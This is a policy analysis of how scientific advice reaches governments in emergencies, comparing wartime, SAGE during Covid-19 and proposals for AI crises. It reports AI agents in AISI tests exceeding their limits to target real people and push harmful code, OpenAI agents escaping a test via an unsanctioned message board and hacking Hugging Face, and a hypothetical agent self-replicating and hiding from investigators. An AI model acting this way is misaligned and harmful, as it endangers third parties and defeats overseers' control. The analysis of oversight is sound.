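Whoever represents SAGE at COBR should be able to explain the full range of its members' views. The advice should cover how many experts agree, why the others differ, and what makes them uncertain. The chair approves the minutes for technical accuracy. Dissenters do not get a statement of their own, unlike the members of the GAC, who attached two annexes to their 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb.

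Only experts with the right security clearance can see intelligence reports, and they must agree with intelligence staff on what they can tell the other experts. In an AI emergency, a few cleared experts could have to judge the most important evidence without their colleagues' help.

Assembling eminent scientists also takes time. Britain has a quicker arrangement for releases of unknown chemicals, biological agents or radiation, in which the UK Health Security Agency co-ordinates joint scientific advice before SAGE is convened. The SAGE guidance describes nothing similar for AI.

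### SAGE during Covid-19

Earlier emergencies had usually needed SAGE for only a short time, but during the pandemic it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett (2025), the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in the report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE gave high-quality advice under intense pressure and did not need fundamental change. But she also found that all four UK governments acted too late.

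Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, held a precautionary SAGE meeting on 22 January 2020, two months before the first lockdown. By 13 March it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated. The government advised people to keep apart on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* finds that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cites modelling in which this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. The accuracy of that figure depends on the model, since nobody can observe what an earlier lockdown would have done.

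A week matters so much because infections multiply. If they double every three days, they grow about fivefold in seven days (2^(7/3) ≈ 5) and by about 60 per cent in two. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modelling group, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most. That delay did some harm, but it cannot explain most of the lost week.

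The questions that scientists worked on probably mattered more. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group spent too little time studying lockdowns in detail in early March because he had not known whether "such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers had not clearly told the scientists what they wanted to achieve or what they would rule out. The physicists who advised on the atomic bomb in 1945 also worked on a narrow question, but officials had given it to them, while Edmunds and his colleagues had to guess what ministers would accept.

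Many of the requests that did arrive were hard to answer. Some were for more detail than the evidence could support, and others were vague. Departments also sent requests straight to SAGE's smaller groups, sometimes with what one chair called "almost impossible timescales". Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, thought senior scientists and officials should have sorted all the requests in one place from early on. Officials began to do this in the summer of 2020. From December, the head of the government's Covid-19 taskforce also attended meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were possible.

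Scientists who are told what ministers will accept may stop examining anything else. To prevent this, Hallett proposes that ministers state their aims and scientists provide a range of options. In March 2020, that would have given the modellers a reason to study a lockdown before anyone in government was ready to order one.

SAGE's scientists heard little back about their advice. Vallance and Whitty carried it to ministers and were careful not to repeat the government's private discussions. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but James Rubin, who chaired the group on public behaviour, said its advice often seemed to "disappear into a black hole". Blackett's scientists, by contrast, could see whether crews had adopted their advice and what happened next, which helped them improve it.

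### Dissent and "following the science"

SAGE's minutes gave a single agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought this gave ministers too narrow a choice. The minutes also only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were, and Whitty later said they should have done so from the beginning.

Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended presenting a single view. He argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which scientist to believe and end up relying on one person. This is a fair objection to presenting unsorted opinions, but a minister can use an agreed view that comes with a confidence rating and a short explanation of the main disagreement. Hallett recommended something similar, though she did not want SAGE to record every variation, because that would take too long.

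Johnson also sought opinions from outside SAGE. On 20 September 2020 he met a group that included dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The inquiry found that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened the one that began in November, or made it unnecessary. Hearing a second opinion did not produce a timely decision, though this does not show that the meeting caused the delay.

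Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance thought the phrase blurred the distinction between advice and policy. Whitty pointed out that ministers were also weighing economic, social and practical questions, as they should. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed that the phrase shifted responsibility onto scientists, because politicians considered the advice and then decided. That may describe what happened in private, but viewers had good reason to think the scientists were in charge, because scientists stood beside ministers at press conferences while nobody represented the other kinds of evidence.

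Johnson told the inquiry that he had seen the limits of the phrase by 28 February, before most of those press conferences, but he and his colleagues kept using it.

### What the government has changed

Some of SAGE's early problems came from its organisers not knowing whom to call. They first invited Wales's chief scientific adviser, whose job did not cover health, and nobody from the Welsh government attended until 11 February. Northern Ireland had no group to interpret SAGE's advice for its ministers until 27 April. The scientist who set one up had been ill from mid-February to late March, and nobody else had done it in his absence.

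Hallett recommended a register of experts for many kinds of emergency, with open calls for applicants. In its response, the UK government (2026) said a register already existed and that, during the year, it would improve how it chose experts. It treated open calls as a longer-term ambition because sorting the applications could take a lot of work. It has also arranged for the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to observe SAGE from the start of an emergency.

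The UK government promised to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but it kept the right to withhold advice that could cause harm if published, particularly in a new kind of emergency. Almost any AI emergency would be new, so officials could use this exception often.

### An incident at AISI

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AI companies give it access to their models by agreement, and it can test the models with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

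On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had given AI agents a hacking exercise, and some of them had gone beyond it to target real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm.

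Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and an error in some instructions led agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the rules. Some agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs affected each other.

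AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It informed GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, before telling the public. The two organisations removed what the agents had left there and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also alerted others affected. It then published a summary for general readers and a longer technical report.

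The summary openly describes AISI's mistakes. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no system designed to watch these tests as they ran. Outside scrutiny matters because AISI was investigating itself. It planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, but the two had not yet settled what the review would cover.

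The public learned much more from AISI than from its American counterpart, CAISI, which had stopped publishing its research. But AISI's summary does not mention when ministers heard about the incident or who was responsible for telling them, so it is better evidence of how the institute informs the public than of how quickly it can warn the government.

### Does AISI have an emergency role?

The SAGE guidance does not give AISI a role. Its list of organisations that provide advice covers subjects including floods, food safety, animal disease, accidents at sea and radioactive releases, but has no entry for AI or cyberattacks. AISI's staff could still join SAGE, because the organisers can invite experts from any part of government. The government has also drafted operational plans for particular catastrophic risks, and one of those may give the institute a role.

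An invitation may come too late if ministers have only a day. In the earlier example of the failing hospital computers, health officials would know the hospitals, AISI would know something about the model, and its developer would know more. The Cabinet Office would have to bring them together, possibly before SAGE could meet.

AISI could help more easily in what the Amber Book calls a "rising tide" crisis, which builds over days, weeks or months. The manual's examples include an outbreak of disease abroad and a forecast of severe weather a week away. An alarming test result could give similar warning. The chief scientific adviser could then call a precautionary meeting of SAGE, but the guidance does not require AISI to report such a result to the adviser.

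| Question | SAGE during Covid-19 | AISI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | Yes for Vallance and Whitty, who briefed the prime minister. Other members relied on them. | Unclear. Its public summary describes no route to ministers. |
| Data access? | Poor at first, because Britain had little capacity for testing people. | Excellent on its own tests, but companies decide which models it sees. |
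| A sponsor with power to act? | Yes, but ministers sometimes acted late or against the advice. | Its department, though the summary names no minister. |
| Quick tests against results? | Only in part. Case numbers showed whether restrictions were working, after a delay. | Yes. It could examine the records of all 122 runs. |
| An independent check? | Several modelling teams compared results, but the minutes left out dissent. | METR was due to review the incident. |

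### China and the European Union

China's national emergency plan, which the Communist Party and the government revised in 2025, covers AI security among other risks and sorts emergencies into four levels of severity. A 2025 guide from China's cybersecurity standards committee also applies four levels to incidents at generative AI services. Agreed levels can save officials from arguing about how serious an event is before they respond. They are less useful if they depend on damage already done, because an AI agent that is spreading quietly might rank low until it is hard to stop.

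The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel whose experts must be independent of AI developers. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a specific risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it.

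The panel can therefore raise a danger that no official has asked about. Edmunds and his colleagues might have used such a right in March 2020. But the alert goes to a regulator, which may choose not to act, and national governments would still have to manage any emergency in their own hospitals or power grids.

Neither arrangement helps until someone reports the problem. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a public health insurer's data portal in June, and the company running the agent doesn't tell the government until September. If the breach were serious, the government's scientists would have lost about three months in which they could have helped.

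### Three rehearsals in Europe

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how officials coped with an imaginary AI emergency. RAND Europe, a research institute, developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research centre in Quebec. They held one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers.

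In the first round, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT to carry out many cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second round, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, and its weights were open, so anyone could run a copy. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would not affect copies of the rival model.

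The officials lacked an agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They had no reliable way to check FlowGPT's dangers themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project.

These two problems can make each other worse. For example, a government could agree to call its crisis committee when attacks close three hospitals in a day, which officials can check for themselves. It might prefer to act earlier, when a model becomes able to carry out such attacks. But if only the developer can measure that ability, the developer in effect decides when the government's threshold has been met.

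National agencies had not assessed how exposed their critical systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not tell which to protect first. Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help during the crisis. The officials also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

British officials would have somewhat more guidance. The Amber Book suggests convening COBR when, for instance, the consequences reach the whole country or exceed what the lead department can handle. But these descriptions are general, so ministers could still argue over whether a wave of cyberattacks fitted them.

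Shamir and colleagues' exercises are useful for finding gaps in a plan but weak evidence of how governments would behave. The players were officials standing in for ministers, and nobody would suffer if they chose badly. All three groups faced the same scenario, so their agreement may partly reflect how the organisers wrote it. No comparison group played with thresholds already in place, so the exercises do not measure how much time thresholds would save.

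The organisers also built some of the difficulties into the story, including the government's financial stake in FlowGPT. The players concluded that governments need their own means of testing AI models. AISI, which helped develop the exercises, exists to give a government those means. The conclusion may well be right, and the dispute over Fable supports it, but an exercise about an untrustworthy source of information was likely to lead players to it. The missing thresholds are stronger evidence, because the officials would presumably have used their own governments' rules if they had known of any that fitted.

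## How far do the wartime lessons carry over to AI, and do current proposals reflect them?

Wartime scientists had three advantages that an adviser in an AI emergency may lack. The records they needed usually belonged to the government they advised, whereas the officials in the European exercises had to rely on a developer's account of what its own model could do. Wartime scientists also studied events that happened repeatedly, and the people they worked with shared their aim of winning the war.

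### Who holds the evidence

Butt didn't need a company's permission to study the photographs when he checked the RAF's bombing claims in 1941. With frontier AI models, however, developers hold most of the evidence and can usually decide how much to share.

Later in 2026, METR, the organisation due to review AISI's July incident, got an unusually close look at one developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified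 tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up.

Governments need to know this because it affects how long they have to prepare. A dangerous ability that they expected in two years at the old pace would arrive in about one year.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers make faster progress. That is a serious reason, since METR's readers worry partly about such progress. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR said much of the redacted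 evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

An earlier Anthropic report shows how much a summary can leave out. The public version, released in August, acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but put the gain at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),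 METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On 27 November a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December to provide the full report, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy could justify keeping the material from the public but not from a committee of Parliament. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the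 investigation but suggested that Congress subpoena the evidence.

Wartime commands also hid their failings from one another, as Larnder's advice on wording reports showed. But ministers had authority over all the commands and could send in someone like Butt. A government that wants the same power over AI companies needs a law or an agreement that covers emergencies. It also needs people who already know the records. METR's staff worked about 1,100 hours, and fitting that into 72 hours would take about 30 people working 12 hours a day, even if none of them needed time to learn how the company kept its data.

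### The first event of its kind

Coastal Command's scientists could compare hundreds of attacks on U-boats. A single event is much less informative. If engineers try a new way of cutting off a runaway AI agent and it works, that one success is a poor reason to trust the method next time, because a method that fails 95 per cent of the time would still work on the first try one time in 20.

War also brought unprecedented events, and the scientists often did worse with these, as in estimating the weight of the German rocket. The open inquiry into the rocket may therefore be a better guide to an AI emergency than the success with depth charges.

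However, smaller incidents may come before an emergency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, described one in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). In July several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Onwurah asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate. If every developer had to report them in the same form, advisers would have records closer to Coastal Command's attack reports.

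Test runs can also supply numbers, as AISI's 122 runs did in July, but the rate of bad behaviour in a test may not hold elsewhere. It may be high because the test used unusual instructions, or low because the model recognised the test and behaved differently. Bomber Command's peacetime flights were a similarly poor guide to how crews would manage over Germany at night.

### Shared aims and private interests

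Cherwell and Tizard disagreed about bombing, but both wanted to defeat Germany. Advisers in an AI crisis may disagree about aims as well as facts. AI companies want to beat one another, and Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasons for secrecy strengthened concerns that such companies put competition ahead of public safety. Governments want to protect the public without losing an industry to a rival country.

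Wartime governments were less united than the comparison with AI suggests. The navy and the RAF fought bitterly over aircraft even though they shared an enemy. By 1949 American scientists disagreed about what their country's goals should be, as well as about whether a hydrogen bomb would work. AI advisers are more likely to face disputes about goals than technical ones such as how deep to set a depth charge. Leaders can ask for technical findings separately from recommendations, so that people who disagree about policy can still use the findings. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (GAC) separated the two in this way in 1949.

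Personal interests are harder to manage. In 1935 Lindemann complained that Tizard and Wimperis took salaries from the Air Ministry. AI experts may have salaries, shares or future jobs at stake. In her letter, Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards existed, but did not accuse him of misusing information.

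METR has interests too. It took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but the company provided free tokens, the units in which developers measure the use of their models. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and tokens. An evaluator might fear losing both if it criticized a company harshly. But in a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a weak survey.

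Excluding everyone with a connection to a developer would leave too few people who understand the models. It is more practical to disclose those connections and to hear from people whose interests conflict, as PSAC's panel on missile defence did.

### When AI does the analysis

METR used most of the free tokens it received from Anthropic to analyse data, so Anthropic's models probably helped to study evidence about Anthropic. There is no sign that this distorted the findings, and the advantage of using AI is speed. Coastal Command's scientists needed months to work through their records, while an AI system might get through a comparable number of records in an hour. That could relieve some of the deadline pressure on advisers.

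But agreement between AI systems may be weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of break-in 20 per cent of the time. If three reviewers made independent mistakes at that rate, all three would miss it in only 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³). Three copies of the same model may share a blind spot, as the followers of Goldman's guru share his errors, and all three would then miss it 20 per cent of the time.

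An adviser can use models from rival developers and have people check a random sample of the records. If the AI has misread 5 per cent of them, someone who checks 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Random checks work well for ordinary errors, but they would not work against a system that deliberately altered the three or four records that mattered, so people would need to read those themselves.

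### How much the history can prove

Even without these differences, the wartime cases would be an uncertain guide. Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance, and partly because they differed from one another. He found that none was a perfect analogue and that the best one depends on how AI develops. The nuclear model might suit AI that needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, while genetic engineering might be closer if dangerous AI is widely accessible.

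Vermeer had a good reason to examine comparisons that people already use, but fame is a poor way to choose evidence. An invented example shows why. Suppose governments face 100 urgent technical disputes, and in half of them the adviser can speak directly to the leader. Access makes no difference, so each group has 10 triumphs and 10 disasters, and the rest end unremarkably. Leaders' memoirs, however, preserve the triumphs of people the leaders knew:

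| | Triumphs that historians know about | Disasters that historians know about | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser had direct access | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 62% |
| Adviser had no direct access | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 29% |

A historian would conclude that access more than doubled the success rate, even though it had no effect. The bias could also understate the effect of access if writers preferred stories about a scheming courtier, as Snow did.

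Many accounts of wartime scientific advice come from people who took part. The best-known account of how R. V. Jones convinced Churchill about the radio beams is Jones's own. Documents can correct such accounts, as Cherwell's minute corrects Snow's, but few documents record what an adviser decided not to say.

There are also few fair comparisons. Even the Butt Report and the dehousing paper, which shared an adviser and a sponsor, differed in subject as well as in the quality of their evidence.

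Warnings are especially hard to judge. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten states have ever acquired them. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, or fears like his may have led governments to prevent what he predicted. An adviser whose warning about AI leads a government to prevent the harm could look mistaken in the same way.

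### The advantage of having a plan

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 helped Strauss and Teller, who already wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, although the test did not show that such a bomb would work or that the United States needed one. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025) describes a similar pattern after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

From 1997, a group of American conservatives argued for overthrowing the Iraqi government. George W. Bush campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy, and his senior officials disagreed about how to use American power. The September 11 attacks had no established connection to Iraq, but they made hostile states and weapons of mass destruction seem like more urgent threats. People who had long worried about both now found it easier to argue for invasion. Few members of the public called for one until officials made the case. Many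 people outside the administration wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, because some of the evidence was secret and they assumed officials knew more.

Buck suggests that an AI disaster could also empower people whose concerns it only loosely resembles. A terrible misuse of AI, for example, might strengthen those who mainly fear that AI will escape human control. They might then choose or carry out policies badly. Replying to Buck, Dylan Matthews cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained an excellent model with less computing power. There were good arguments that this made export controls on chips more important, but he thought the news had probably helped opponents of the controls.

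Buck says he is not an expert and had read only a little about the war. A reader objected that he had left out oil, and cited reports that officials planned an invasion before the attacks. If the reader is right, Buck has the motives wrong, but the attacks still gave officials an occasion to carry out an existing plan. A bigger weakness is that one war, chosen because it fits the argument, cannot show how often crises have this effect. Buck himself notes that Covid-19 did not make leaders comparably afraid of worse pandemics.

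Having a plan ready was also an advantage in the British bombing dispute. Air Ministry planners had a scheme for attacking 43 towns months before ministers reviewed the campaign, and their critics had no equally developed plan for striking Germany. David Manheim, another of Buck's readers, therefore wanted people to prepare clear plans for governing AI after a serious warning. Good plans can still go unused, as the State Department's plans for postwar Iraq largely did. A leader needs rival plans on file, and should ask each adviser whether they recommended the same measure a month earlier. If so, the adviser should explain what the emergency has changed.

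### What current proposals would change

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes the most direct route to a leader. Its plan would enlarge CAISI, the American testing centre, and legally make the centre's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. The centre would then have much firmer access than it had in 2026, when the White House reportedly made informal requests to its staff.

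The plan would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, the latter about 7 to 15 times CAISI's budget in mid-2025. It includes 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing centre. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole a copy could run the model, so the centre could not do those tests without a secure place to keep the weights.

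The plan is weaker on getting data and checking advice. It would start with voluntary agreements and only ask officials to study whether the government needs powers to demand access or evidence. Auditors would review the centre after three years, too late to help a president who has to judge an estimate the same day. A single principal adviser could become another Cherwell. The power to call senior officials together reduces that danger because other departments would hear the advice, but they might have no one able to question it.

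A second proposal from the same organisation, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), would have research centres check the NSA's decisions about frontier models. Under Trump's June order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The centres work under long-term government contracts and do not depend on developers for money. They have secure buildings and suitable staff, though an extra assessment would take time. However, they would not be fully independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose them.

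*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on outside verification organisations for testing.

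The SAFE AI Act would do the most to give the government its own view of the evidence. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's estimate held, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it used to make in about three years. The secretary might have to use the emergency power before the evaluators arrived, much as Lutnick acted on Fable with little published evidence.

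Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three specified ways. Anthropic called these sensible policies. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they already were.

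| Question | Enlarged CAISI | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access? | Yes, to the president, by law. | To the Commerce Department. | To the Commerce Department. | To the Commerce Department, after an assessment ends. |
| Data access? | Voluntary at first. | Strong, from inside the companies. | Depends on what outside verifiers can see. | Depends on what registered evaluators can see. |
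| A sponsor with power to act? | The president, if he wants the advice. | The commerce secretary, who could halt a model. | The government could block dangerous models. | The government, but only above a high threshold. |
| Quick tests against results? | Yes, once it has staff and secure computers. | Yes, but evaluators might not start for 18 months. | Mainly tests made before an emergency. | Periodic evaluations, which might miss a sudden change. |
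| An independent check? | Later audits, but none within hours. | Evaluators check companies, but a second team would have to check the evaluators. | Verifiers check companies. | Evaluators check companies that may be paying them. |

These bills are mainly designed to regulate models, so they do less to organise advice. Regulating and advising can conflict, because an official who approved a model has a reason to doubt that it later caused a disaster. A separate group should therefore investigate, even if the regulator did careful work.

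The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could do assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private evaluators. It also warns that CAISI's capacity to carry out assessments limits how effective a rule requiring them can be.

The White House is pursuing a voluntary version. On 3 December its task force and company leaders set deadlines under an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. In an emergency, the auditors' usefulness would depend largely on whether they could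 call the government without the client's permission. METR's right to disclose redactions shows that a company can agree to give up some control, but it would have to give up more to let an auditor warn officials.

CNAS wants stronger legal protection for employees who report dangers. That could have helped people like Franck's group in 1945, whose report reached Washington through a superior who doubted it. Leaders would also need practice in using such warnings. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says policymakers rarely receive briefings on AI, and that the few they get tend to be high-level and sanitised because the government has too few experts.

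### Seventy-two hours under two designs

In the earlier example, an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers, and its developer insists the copies are harmless. A cloud-computing firm reports 12 copies at 9 am on Monday. The agent has paid for space in 40 more data centres from 9 am on Thursday, so the government has 72 hours to act. Engineers can isolate two copies an hour, but isolating a copy also cuts off businesses that share its server, so officials want evidence first. Shutting down whole data centres would do far more damage.

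The developer is wrong. The number of copies doubles every day, reaching 24 on Tuesday, 48 on Wednesday and 96 on Thursday. At that rate, 24 copies make about 0.7 new ones an hour, so the engineers can catch up, but 96 copies make about 2.8 an hour, which is more than the engineers can isolate. They can no longer catch up once there are about 69 copies, after roughly 60 hours.

In one design, an evaluator hired by the developer reports to the commerce secretary, under a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft. The other design combines the SAFE AI Act's evaluators with a second team from a government-funded research centre and a director who has direct access to the president.

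| Hours after the report | Evaluator hired by the developer | Government evaluators and a second team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | The evaluator sees the developer's logs, which cover only the original 12 copies. | Evaluators inside the company read the same logs. Cloud firms also send billing records, under an agreement made in advance. |
| 6 to 18 | The evaluator finds nothing alarming in the logs. | The developer predicts no new copies in these 12 hours, and the evaluators predict about six. The billing records show six. |
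| 24 | The commerce secretary tells the president that the developer sees no danger. | The second team has counted the copies separately and agrees. Both teams brief the president, with the developer there to object. The president orders engineers to isolate the copies. |
| 39 | The evaluator asks for the billing records. | The engineers isolate the last copy. |
| 66 | The evaluator finishes its assessment and warns the commerce secretary. | |
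| 72 | The secretary tells the president that there are 96 copies. The president must shut down data centres or let the agent spread. | |

The evaluator in the middle column reported at once. The draft rule would have allowed it to wait until hour 138.

The billing records mattered most. If the hired evaluator had received them on Monday, it could have counted the copies just as well, whoever was paying it. Who paid the evaluator would matter more if the records were ambiguous and one reading was much better for its client. The second team would have mattered more if the government's evaluators had miscounted.

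If the developer had been right, the test would have shown no new copies by early Tuesday. Both designs would then have led to the correct decision, but the government's would have used more staff and exposed other customers' billing records.

The test could also be falsely reassuring, because an agent that noticed the investigation might stop copying itself for a day and keep the count steady. The RAF's early searches for radio beams found nothing, although the beams existed. Before the count begins, the president's advisers should agree what to do if it stays at 12. They could at least block the leases due to start on Thursday, since this would do little harm if the developer is right.
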